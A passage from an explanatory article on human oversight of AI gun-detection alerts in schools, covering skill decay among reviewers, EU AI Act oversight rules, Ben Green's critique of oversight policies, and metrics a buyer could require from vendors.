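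None of these changes would have prevented the lockdown at Lawton Chiles. A district could test them in a drill by sending a harmless alert, canceling it, and asking every recipient five minutes later what they believe is happening.

### Keeping the skill to check

As software takes over more of the checking, reviewers get less practice. Gan and Gan modeled an organization that decides how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. With the least informative checker, the organization caught 86.8 percent of errors while the checker worked and 75.0 percent when it first failed. With the most informative checker, the organization let staff stop practicing. It caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when it first failed. These simulated figures depend on the costs and forgetting rates that Gan and Gan chose.

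After several medical centers introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort might explain some of the fall.

A gun-detection company would most likely face this problem if it used a second model to remove the easy false alarms. Analysts would then see fewer alerts, and harder ones, and might struggle if the model failed or the company switched it off. Other industries require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan note that American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, and that reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Analysts could get similar practice by reviewing staged alerts without the second model's help, which would also show whether they still need it.

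### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

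Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where this requirement is deemed disproportionate. This is the "both must confirm" rule, so its value depends on how often the two people make the same mistakes.

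These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The two-person rule would not cover a camera system that recognizes guns but not people. Such a system might still count as high-risk, because the list includes systems used to dispatch police. The Act does not apply to American schools.

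In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued against relying on such requirements, because people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing it when it fails. Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

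Green's objection is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be present. It is less convincing as a claim that reviewers can't catch errors, since the district's reviewers at Kenwood recognized the error within two minutes. His demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable, and a school district can write it into a contract.

### What a buyer should measure

Rechecking cancelled alerts is a poor way to find missed guns. In the worked example, the very good reviewer cancels an alert for a real gun about once in 10,000 alerts, so somebody could recheck thousands of cancelled alerts and find nothing. Staged alerts are far more efficient because the district knows which ones show a gun. The harmless staged alerts should come from the detector's own past false alarms.

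The test also has to be large enough to give a precise error rate. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 2 of 100 harmless alerts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 7 percent, or about 5 to 70 false dispatches per 1,000 alerts. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Few districts could run a test that large, but a vendor could run it across all its analysts and let an outside auditor choose the clips.

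A buyer should ask for these figures at least once a year:

- The reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate on staged alerts that arrive unannounced during normal shifts, with separate results for daylight and darkness.
- The time to a decision on those same alerts, as a median and for the slowest 5 percent, so that the speed and the accuracy describe the same work.
- The number of real alerts that the detector raised, and how many the reviewers confirmed and cancelled.
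- The outcome of every dispatch, with real guns, replicas, harmless objects and cases where police found nothing counted separately, including any dispatch that followed a cancelled alert.
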